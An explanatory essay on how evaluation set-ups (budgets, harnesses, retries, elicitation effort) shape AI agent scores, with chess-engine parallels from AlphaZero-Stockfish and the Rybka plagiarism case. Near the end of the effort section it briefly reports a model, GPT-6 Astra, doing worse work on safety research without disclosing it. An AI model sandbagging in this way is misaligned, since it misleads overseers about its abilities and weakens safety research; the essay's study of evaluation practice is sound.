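An older model can outperform newer ones when the budget is small. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord points to a METR graph on which OpenAI's o1 does better than the later o3 and GPT-5 when all three have few tokens, and the newer models overtake it only at larger token budgets.

A test of AI agents on a research problem shows several changes of order. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models. NanoGPT is a small language model, and in this version of the speedrun an agent tries to reduce the number of training steps it needs to reach a set quality. Prime Intellect, an AI company, lists each model's best result after 24 hours and at the end of the run. These were the top ten entries, with fewer steps being better:

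| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, first scaffold | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, second scaffold | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,170 | 3,110 | 1.9 |
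| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 |

Opus 4.8 was last of these ten after a day and fifth at the end. It overtook GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which had been 80 steps ahead, even though Opus 4.8 had a slightly shorter run. Sonnet 5 fell from fourth to eighth, but it also had one of the shortest runs.

The two leaders, Fable 5 and Opus 5, kept their places with a larger budget. Fable's final margin over Opus is partly due to a run three times as long, but both also led when Prime Intellect compared the models' best runs at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal output tokens. Counting experiments instead of hours barely changed the order. The company warns that results vary a great deal between runs, so some of the smaller changes of order may be luck. A short test seems enough to identify the strongest models here, but not to rank the rest.

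### Dearer progress or longer tasks?

If the newest models do better only with a larger budget, some of their lead comes from the extra spending. Ord suspected that this was true of METR's time horizons, and compared them to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical. To test this, he calculated an hourly cost for each model by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the time a human would need for it. If a model costs $240 to run on a task that takes a human two hours, its hourly cost is $120, about the same as that of the human engineers on METR's graph.

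Each model has a "sweet spot" where its hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, a 1% increase in spending lengthens the time horizon by more than 1%, and beyond it by less. The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranges from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3.

The models became much more expensive near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. The longer task therefore cost about 25 times as much, though it was less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than a human.

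Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord saw this as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, in which case practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He noted that his sample was small and that METR seemed to have based some of its estimates of OpenAI's prices on o1, an expensive model.

His method probably also overstates the cost of a typical task. The budget on METR's graph is a limit for each task, and it must cover the most expensive successes that raise the time horizon, including those on tasks longer than the horizon. Dividing this limit by the horizon can give a high hourly cost even if most tasks of that length cost much less.

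Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed with Ord's conclusion, because longer tasks also cost more when humans do them. Suppose one model costs $5 to run on a task for which a human would charge $100, and its successor costs $50 to run on a task for which a human would charge $1,000. The cost has grown tenfold, but each model costs 5% as much as the human. Such progress can continue without making AI less competitive. Raising spending from 5% to 100% of the human's price could also improve results, but a company can do that only once, because beyond that point the human is cheaper.

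Greenblatt expected each model's costs to grow in proportion to task length up to some point, as a human's do, and much faster after that. He thought better models mainly move that point towards longer tasks. His graphs used invented data, and he only suspected that they described progress in 2025. He also allowed for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thought had probably benefited from much higher spending relative to human cost.

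AISI's data on tokens and human working time can test part of this. If tokens grow as t^α, where t is the human time and α is between about 0.7 and 1, then the tokens per hour of human work grow as

t^(α − 1)

If α is 1, an agent uses the same number of tokens per human hour on tasks of any length. If α is 0.7, a task ten times as long needs only five times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per human hour falls by half. Longer tasks alone could therefore explain a large increase in token use, which supports Greenblatt.

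These figures don't settle the dispute, because AISI counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, by any model. Customers also pay for failed attempts. The figures are also in tokens, not dollars, so hourly costs could still rise if only the newest and most expensive models can do the longest tasks. A better test would track the cost of successive models as a share of human cost, on tasks near the limit of each model's ability.

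Evaluators can make comparisons fairer before they know whether a larger budget changes who is ahead. They could set each task's budget at a fixed share, say 10%, of what it would cost to have a human do it. Longer tasks would then get larger budgets, and no model could gain simply by spending a larger share than its rivals.

### Humans and agents on the same budget

The lead has often switched between humans and agents as the budget grew. In METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of AI research engineering problems, agents did better than human experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. According to METR, the lead also switched in PaperBench, a 2025 test.

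In July 2026, METR looked for the crossing point on the main NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a set quality as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. People had already worked on the problem for two years and had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR started six AI models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on improving it.

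To estimate what humans would have achieved with the same money, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model judge the effort behind past records. Both methods suggested people needed very roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost had stayed fairly steady since early 2025, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

Most of the agents improved quickly and then slowed down. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while $10,000 of human work should gain 4%. The expenditure horizon, the budget at which humans caught up, was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The contest's maintainer judged some of the agents' changes too brittle to accept, and excluding them left about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

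Which agent came out ahead depended on the assumed cost of human work. If human work cost $1,000 per 1% improvement, GPT-5.5's horizon would be $40 longer than Opus 4.8's. At $10,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8's would be $5,000 longer. GPT-5.5's lead at the lower cost may not mean much, because the agents had gained only 0.16% and 0.12% by that point.

METR explains the crossing with an analogy to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the fruit within its reach but can't reach the higher branches, so running it for longer or a second time adds little. A human works more slowly but can reach more of the tree. The agents' work on NanoGPT fits the analogy. They spent most of their effort adjusting settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs", whereas human contributors more often changed the model's architecture or the software that trained it.

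The analogy also suggests that the starting point matters. The March record already included some changes made by AI, so other agents may have already found some of the easy improvements, making these agents look weaker than they were. These agents' scaffold was also inefficient, with experiments taking up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR thought a better scaffold would make the same gains cheaper but probably wouldn't increase the largest gain by much.

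Other agents, given a much larger budget, have beaten people. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 spent two weeks on the version of the speedrun that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 graphics processors, which would cost $35,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930, an improvement of only 2%. Without an estimate of what people would have charged for the same improvement, we can't tell whether the agents were cheaper.

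The budget at which humans overtake agents also changes as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR has tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. On some tasks, humans may now overtake agents only at budgets larger than anyone has tested, if at all.

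## How much of a score belongs to those who set the system up?

METR gave every agent in its NanoGPT trial the same $10,000. It also chose the scaffold they all ran in, and thought a better one would have achieved the same gains for less money. Equal budgets and equal machines don't account for the work people do before a test starts. That work can unintentionally favour one side, because researchers usually know their own system much better than the one they compare it with.

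### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind's 2017 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish is the best-known case in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. The games were played on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while 64 newer TPUs trained the network on the results.

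For the match, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs. Stockfish 8 ran 64 threads, with 1 GB of memory for its hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed. Each side had exactly one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. This 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, less than the 130 ChessBase reported.

Four TPUs and 64 threads are hard to compare, which is why Kappe proposed the Leela ratio. But much of the criticism was about how DeepMind had set up Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the time control, the number of threads and the memory in a statement that Pineta copied to the forum of the chess site Lichess, in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend extra time on them, but that work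 was useless with a fixed minute per move. Another critic, Collados, quoted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), pointed out that most contests give each player a total time for the whole game. Romstad also said that nobody had properly tested Stockfish with so many threads.

The memory setting drew the most detailed complaint. A poster in the TalkChess thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that Stockfish, at 70 million positions per second and 10 bytes per entry, would write about 700 MB to the table every second, enough to overwrite the whole table about 40 times during each move. The poster's usual tests gave a single thread 64 MB for a 60-second game, while each thread in the match had an average of 16 MB for a 60-second move. The shortage was especially harmful because Stockfish's threads share their findings through this table.

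Another poster, hgm, asked whether anyone had measured a benefit from more memory, and how much AlphaZero would have gained from an opening book and a flexible clock. Stockfish's developers later tested the effect of memory and found that too little lowered their engine's rating by almost 50 Elo points in the worst case, in games with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. Stockfish 8 was also a year old, and the newest version was over 40 points stronger in fast games between the two. Together these figures nearly equal AlphaZero's lead, but they come from much faster games, where Elo differences tend to be larger, so they don't show that a well-prepared Stockfish would have matched AlphaZero.

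Stockfish also had no opening book, which would have given it prepared and more varied replies. AlphaZero had White in eight of the preprint's ten sample games. Three of those eight reached the same position after White's eleventh move, and Stockfish lost all three. Silver and colleagues did play 100-game matches from each of 12 common human openings, and AlphaZero won them convincingly. But with one colour in the Kan variation of the Sicilian Defence, AlphaZero won three games, drew 40 and lost seven, according to ChessBase.

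The set-up may also have affected one of the preprint's broader findings. AlphaZero gained more Elo points from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which Silver and colleagues took as evidence against the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. But a hash table that is too small hurts a long search more than a short one. If the researchers used the same 1 GB for these tests, lack of memory caused part of the flattening in Stockfish's curve. A poor set-up can therefore make a system look weaker than it is on a capability curve as well as in a single score.

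### The 2018 matches

DeepMind's team published a full paper in *Science* in December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. chess24 asked whether it would end the controversy. The new main match changed most of the conditions that critics had objected to:

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours plus 15 seconds per move |
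| Stockfish 8's threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish 8's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 155 |
| Draws | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero's losses | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |

Stockfish also had endgame tablebases this time. AlphaZero still won clearly, but its lead had halved. Luck probably doesn't explain the drop, because the 95% range for the lead was about 67 to 134 Elo points before and 44 to 60 this time. Better preparation may not explain all of it, because slower games produce more draws and smaller Elo differences between the same two engines.

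In additional matches, AlphaZero beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. It also outscored Stockfish 8 with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Some readers still objected to the old version in the main match. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, replied in *Alphazero news* (matthewlai, 2018) that the team could not have used a version released after it finished the paper.

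The critics were therefore right about the set-up, although AlphaZero was the stronger player anyway. Stockfish's version and settings held it back in 2017 more than its hardware did, and a faster machine would have filled its small hash table even sooner. Testers therefore need to check more than a baseline's computing power, and the simplest precaution is to ask its developers which version and settings they would enter in a serious contest.

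### Letting a model answer again

Evaluators of language models have to decide whether a model may change its answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and invited them after each to refine it or try something different. In the half of the attempts without feedback on correctness, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. The table shows how many percentage points the additional answers added to the score for the first one:

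| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

On HealthBench, raising the token budget more than 600-fold added only 0.3 points. Letting the model answer more than once also raised the score, and most of that gain came within three answers. An evaluator who accepted only one answer would have missed that gain, however many tokens the model was allowed.

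Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. An attempt got credit for any right answer, with or without feedback. Feedback mainly stopped models from settling on a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating itself. With feedback, 46% ended that way, and about half ended with a correct answer.

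On TerminalBench, feedback seems to have helped models find the useful changes sooner. They made 90% of their gain within five answers with feedback and within 14 without it.

### Would a real user have that feedback?

McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the work, such as running code, a formal proof or the output of a tool. This is often possible in cyber attacks. An intruder who tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works, so a test of what an attacker could do should usually give the model the same feedback.

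The feedback on SWE-Bench Pro came from the benchmark's own tests. A programmer can run code and see whether it crashes, but someone asking for a new feature may not have tests that define exactly when it is finished. Similarly, the feedback on FrontierMath relied on known answers, which a mathematician working on an open problem doesn't have. A computer can check a formal proof of a new theorem, but writing one is a different task from submitting a number.

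Nothing really comparable to the feedback in these tests exists for medical advice or an open question in history. Without that feedback, a user also has to work out which of several answers to keep.

The effect of counting only the last answer would depend heavily on the task. Models working on HealthBench often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, they kept their correct answers, so this rule did not lower their scores. In a small pilot, a separate language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. But in a 2024 study that METR quotes, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that common ways of choosing among samples stopped improving after several hundred samples when no automatic checker was available.

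METR also recommends telling agents how their work will be scored. An agent that knows any correct answer will count should submit many different answers. If it knows only its last answer counts, it should stop once it is confident. Two evaluators could therefore use the same model, tools and token budget and still get different scores because only one told the agent the scoring rule.

### One long run or ten short ones

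At the full token budget, ten separate attempts beat one long attempt on all five of these benchmarks when success on any one of the ten counted. The ten attempts pulled ahead at about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but needed at least 5 million on TerminalBench and 9 million on FrontierMath.

Newer models generally gained less from separate attempts on every benchmark. At the full FrontierMath budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one. Giving every model ten short attempts may therefore make older models look closer to newer ones than they would in long runs. Using the same method for every model is consistent, but it can still suit some models better than others.

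METR treats both choosing the best of several attempts and dividing a budget across tasks as part of the harness. An evaluator could spend $10 on every task, or average $10 per task by spending less on easy tasks and more on hard ones. The total cost is the same, but the second method will probably score higher if the evaluator or the model can tell which tasks are hard.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation

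AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, summarises how its staff run these experiments. AISI's Science of Evaluations team had spent two months standardising the work because existing methods were inconsistent and often failed to carry over from one model or task to another. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

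The protocol is a checklist covering experimental design, skill in building the set-up, and record-keeping. In the order an evaluator would probably use them, its main steps are:

1. Choose a suitable baseline, such as the model with a simple prompt, so that there is something to measure improvement against.
2. Decide what kind of analysis the experiment needs.
3. Run a pilot study, which can reveal a broken tool or an ambiguous task before the expensive runs begin.
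4. Keep information about the test tasks out of the tuning process, and account for any differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for the final test.
5. Look for egregious failures and fix them, and check that the model uses its tools properly.
6. Work through the prompting techniques that might help, including asking the model to reason step by step, and improve the scaffold.
7. Report what failed as well as what worked, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments.

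The fourth step matters because trying many set-ups produces lucky winners. Suppose that an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks, and that every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, so the best of the 20 will score about

50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%

on average, where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The apparent gain of 9 points would vanish on new tasks. An evaluator can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

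AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A novice might type a simple request, while an expert team could build a scaffold in which several copies of the model criticise each other's plans. Testing both set-ups shows how much of the danger depends on the attacker's skill.

The protocol can make an evaluator's work more careful and easier to repeat, but no checklist can show that they have found the best set-up. AISI itself describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts as norms that are still evolving.

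### Two scores for the same Astra model

On ARC-AGI-3, two reasonable set-ups gave the same model very different scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that this run used an adapter for OpenAI's models. On ARC Prize's standard harness, the model scored 70.3%.

The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they preserve. A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes many moves, and the model works out the rules as it plays. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

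ARC Prize had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
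| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapter mattered more than the effort setting. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, the model beat its best score on the standard harness by 34 points and cost less to run. On the standard harness, the highest effort setting also cost the least, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves when it understood the game. Anyone who plotted only the standard results would have concluded that the model depended heavily on reasoning effort.

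### The case for each figure

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare providers consistently. Every model gets the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. It originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard so that the test would measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers around it. A test with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, supports this concern. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, then 0% on an unfamiliar one.

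OpenAI's adapter is a different kind of help, because it contains no strategy for the games and uses general features that any developer can switch on. When OpenAI complained about an earlier result, ARC-AGI creator François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to all users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

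A common interface also puts a company's model at a disadvantage if it leaves out a feature the model depends on. In 2017, Stockfish and AlphaZero both had one minute per move, but this rule disabled a part of Stockfish that its developers had spent years improving. The adapter score is therefore the better guide to what a customer can get from Astra. The standard score measures how well the model performs when it has to write its own notes, which is a narrower ability than solving the games.

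The choice of harness can change the ranking as well as the score. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI reported 38.3% for Sol with its reasoning preserved and its context condensed. But Opus 5 can also gain from a better harness. The Strands Agents team, which develops an open-source toolkit for building agents, reported 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, though ARC Prize still lists the model at 30.2%.

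These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of OpenAI's apparent progress came from the harness. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92.1 points. The technology site TNW admitted making this comparison itself, in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The two numbers differ in both model and harness, and there are two ways to separate the effects:

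| Order of the changes | Due to the model | Due to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model first, then the harness | 54.9 points | 37.2 points |
| Change the harness first, then the model | 61.6 points | 30.5 points |

The harness accounts for 33% to 40% of the gain, and the model for the rest. The split is approximate because OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself, and because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room to show further improvement. Even by the lower estimate, the newer model gains 55 points.

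### What makes an ARC Prize score verified

ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from tasks the public has not seen. When it tests commercial models, it requires the provider to agree not to keep the data. It also compares scores on public and hidden tasks to look for signs that a model has been fitted to the test. Tools such as code execution are off by default, and ARC Prize must declare any it turns on. It calculates costs from retail prices and publishes the model's settings.

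ARC Prize reports scores from a single run instead of averaging several. This keeps costs down but makes small differences between scores unreliable. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores of 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort may differ only by chance.

The policy also caps the cost of a run on the hidden tasks used for commercial models at $10,000. All 12 GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than that, from $17,332 to $49,791. ARC Prize may have had good reason to make an exception, since a lower limit would have cut off the results, but what it did doesn't match the written rule.

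ARC Prize has promised to label the two harnesses separately, but its results table has only one column for ARC-AGI-3. That column lists both GPT-5.6's 7.78%, which came from the standard harness, and GPT-6's 99.95%, which only the adapter could have produced. A reader who relies on the column would repeat the comparison that TNW regretted.

### How to state the effort behind a score

Computing costs leave out most of the human work, so evaluators need to report it separately. Staff hours are the most familiar measure, and an evaluator can convert them to money. But the number of hours needed depends on the staff's experience. Someone who knows Stockfish can correct its memory setting in a minute, while a newcomer might never notice the problem. The evaluator should also say whether the staff had worked with the model before and whether its developer advised them.

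The number of configurations tried is easier to count. It should include the failures, because readers can't judge the best of 20 results if they see only that one. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, call it "benchmaxxing" when someone repeats an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. The same activity is legitimate elicitation if the evaluator reports every configuration and tests the best one on new tasks.

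Evaluators should also say how many tasks they used for tuning and how closely these resembled the final test. Ten hours spent on general tools might help with many kinds of work, while the same time spent on one game could produce a harness like the one with which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%, but 0% when the game changed.

Further training should be listed separately, with the amount of data and compute used, because it changes the model itself and affects who could reproduce the result. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can train the model further, but one who can reach it only through a company's servers can do so only if the company offers further training.

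An evaluator could then plot the score against effort, as others plot it against compute. Suppose a team reaches 40% after 10 hours of work, 52% after 20, 55% after 30 and 55.5% after 40. More work of the same kind would probably add little. But a plateau in effort is weaker evidence of a limit than a plateau in compute, because one new idea can raise the score suddenly. For example, preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves added 37 points to its best score, and rewriting the prompt on the standard harness might never have revealed this.

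Set-up effort alone may also not eliminate deliberate underperformance by a model. OpenAI reported a case of this in November 2026, when it found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

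## Who settles disputes, and what makes a ruling hold?

An entrant's score may partly reflect other people's work. Chess programmers have shared ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which nobody patented, and several have published the complete source code of their strong engines. Contest organisers have therefore had to decide what counts as copying.

The ICGA's Tournament Rule 2 required every program to be the original work of its developers. A team that used other people's game-playing code had to name those people on its entry form. The tournament director could demand a listing of the code and, after taking expert advice, reject a close derivative of another program.

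van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, describe three early disqualifications. In 1989, organisers expelled Quickstep after four rounds because it was an unauthorised version of another program, Mephisto Almeria. In 2003, they excluded List because its author refused to let anyone inspect the code.

The third case was LION++ in 2006. Jonathan Schaeffer and Yngvi Björnsson inspected the program separately, and both concluded that it was not original. The team had credited Fabien Letouzey, who wrote the engine Fruit, in the program's comments but not on the entry form, because they had misread the rule. The ICGA expelled the program after four rounds but did not ban the team, which later returned with a different program.

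### The case against Rybka

Letouzey had also published Fruit's source code. Vasik Rajlich released the first strong version of Rybka, 1.0 beta, about six months after Letouzey released Fruit 2.1. In March 2011, 14 chess programmers, including Letouzey, asked the ICGA to investigate whether Rybka derived from Fruit.

The ICGA formed a panel of programmers and other experts, run by a secretariat of Robert Hyatt, Mark Lefler and Harvey Williamson. The investigators did not have Rybka's source code, so they had to reverse-engineer the files that users run.

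They concluded that almost all of the evaluation function in Rybka 1.0 beta came from Fruit. The two programs used the same formulas for valuing most pieces on each square and the same methods for counting available moves and judging the king's safety. Engines often share individual features, but the secretariat reported that Rybka's evaluation was 7.5 standard deviations from those of other programs and nearly identical to Fruit's.

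An earlier version of Rybka also appeared to contain hundreds of lines from Hyatt's engine, Crafty, including obsolete code that Hyatt had left in by accident. Shared useless code is better evidence of copying than a shared good method, because two programmers are much less likely to arrive at it independently.

The secretariat also pointed out that Rybka's rating had risen from about 2064 to 2919 in little over a year. This is weaker evidence, because Rajlich could have gained many points by studying Fruit's ideas and writing his own code. He said he had gone through Fruit's source "forwards and backwards" and taken many things from it, but he guessed Rybka would have been only 20 points weaker without it.

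The panel voted 16 to 0 that Rajlich had broken the rule. Søren Riis, a computer scientist and moderator of the Rybka forum, objected that the panel had started with 34 members. The ICGA replied that voting was voluntary. The result would mean less if members with doubts tended to stay silent or leave. Ed Schröder, for example, signed the original complaint and joined the panel, but then asked the ICGA to remove his name.

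*Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships* (Levy, 2011) announced on June 28 that five ICGA executives had unanimously found Rajlich guilty of plagiarising Crafty and Fruit. They disqualified him from the championships of 2006 to 2010, banned him for life, and demanded that he return his trophies and prize money. The ICGA named Zappa the 2007 champion and reassigned the next three titles as well.

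Rajlich had barely defended himself, though Levy had invited him to respond six times between February and June. In a short email in May, Rajlich denied that Rybka included other people's game-playing code, apart from standard exceptions, and said the rule's phrase about derived code was vague.

### What the critics disputed

Rajlich had a point about the wording. When ChessBase asked Levy whether copying six, 12 or 200 lines would make a program a derivative, he declined to set a number. He said copying a whole procedure for evaluating pawns would be too much, but probably nobody would notice one clever line. Krzysztof Siewicz, a free-software expert whom van den Herik and colleagues consulted for their article, noted that Rule 2 went further than copyright law. A programmer could legally write a new version of someone else's algorithm and still have to declare it to the ICGA.

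Levy later described the offence more narrowly. In a statement quoted in *Rybka Ban Reaffirmed by ICGA*, he said that Rajlich should have obtained Letouzey's permission and named him on the entry forms, but had done neither. Anyone with the forms could check whether they named Letouzey, but omitting him broke the rule only if Rybka's code derived from his, which remained a technical question.

The evidence was also much stronger for some years than for others. The panel examined Rybka versions up to 2.3.2a and concentrated on 1.0 beta. Rybka 3 came out in August 2008, after the grandmaster Larry Kaufman took over its evaluation function, yet the ICGA annulled the titles from 2008, 2009 and 2010 too. The programmers who complained had suggested treating later versions as derivatives until someone proved otherwise. That presumption was defensible because Rajlich could have offered his source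 code for inspection, but it meant he lost three titles mainly on an inference from older versions.

Several people involved had a stake in the outcome. Hyatt had written one of the two programs that Rajlich was accused of copying. Williamson belonged to the HIARCS team, which gained the 2008 title. Programmers of Zappa, HIARCS, Junior and Shredder had signed the complaint, and all four programs gained a full or shared title.

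van den Herik and colleagues reply that athletics officials wouldn't ignore a report of doping because it came from a rival. That is a good reason to accept a rival's complaint, but not to let a rival help run the investigation. Their article concludes that the process was fair, and Levy is one of its authors, so it is best read as the ICGA's defence.

The two sides also disagree about why Chris Whittington, a programmer who supported Rajlich, was not on the panel. The ICGA says the secretariat found his reply to a routine email check rude, and he declined a later invitation to reapply. In the forum thread *FIDE Rules on ICGA*, Whittington and Schröder accused Hyatt of deliberately keeping Whittington out, which Hyatt denied. One more vote would not have changed the result, but a written dissent might have made the report more convincing to people who suspected bias.

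The ban had little force outside the ICGA's own events. In ChessBase's *Feedback on the ICGA/Rybka disqualification scandal*, Cock de Gorter, chairman of the Dutch computer chess association, said its board had serious doubts about the decision and would not apply the sanctions. Rybka also played in TCEC, finishing third in Season 4 in 2013.

### What FIDE ruled

Rajlich and Whittington took their complaint to the Ethics Commission of FIDE, the world chess federation, as case 2/2012. The commission agreed to consider whether the ICGA's officials had failed to act impartially, according to the blog Chess for All Ages (2013). It decided the case in 2014 and delivered its judgment in 2015. The parties could quote from the judgment but not publish all of it, so most of what is publicly known comes from extracts that one side or the other chose.

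The FIDE Ethics Commission did not review the disqualification because it considered the ICGA solely responsible for interpreting its own tournament rules. According to an extract in the TalkChess thread *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*, "no FIDE organ has appeal competence" over that decision. Williamson quoted the commission as finding no evidence that the ICGA's executive committee had been biased, and the commission dismissed that part of the complaint.

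The commission did uphold the complaint about the lifetime ban. According to the extract in Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015), it ruled unanimously that the ICGA had imposed the ban "in absence of a clear statutory basis and without sufficient procedural guarantees", and had therefore violated paragraphs 2.2 and 2.2.10 of FIDE's Code of Ethics. The commission sanctioned the ICGA with a warning and invited it to bring its statutes into line with FIDE's principles and rules.

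Hyatt wrote that there had been no ruling against the ICGA, which is hard to reconcile with the commission finding a violation and issuing a warning. But the commission didn't clear Rajlich, because it never decided whether he had copied anything.

By Hyatt's account, FIDE's own rules limited such bans to three years, but he thought a lifetime ban would have been acceptable if the ICGA's written rules had provided for one. The ICGA drew up a written list of penalties, including bans of any length, only in 2011, after all five tournaments. The commission's reference to procedural guarantees suggests that a written penalty alone would not have been enough.

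The finding on impartiality covered only the executive committee, which the commission considered solely responsible for the decision, and not the secretariat, which had gathered the evidence. In another case that year, the commission recognised that an appearance of bias could be enough for a member to stand aside, and two of its five members did so (FIDE, 2014). By that standard, Hyatt and Williamson would have had good reason to stand aside.

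FIDE was not very open about its own ruling. In December 2014, the commission decided to publish its register of cases and its judgments, but FIDE's *List of Decisions* begins with cases from 2014 and so omits the Rybka case.

### TCEC's two-out-of-three rule

Originality became harder to define when engines began using neural networks, because a programmer could train a new network and run it on someone else's engine. TCEC set out a rule for this in 2018, before Season 14 began. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 14 starts this Monday* divides a neural-network engine into three parts:

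1. The code that trains the network.
2. The network itself, including its weights, the numbers it learns in training.
3. The engine that runs the network during a game.

At least two of an entry's engine, training code and network had to be unique. A programmer who trained a new network but used Leela Chess Zero's engine and training code would therefore fail, while one who also wrote a new engine would pass.

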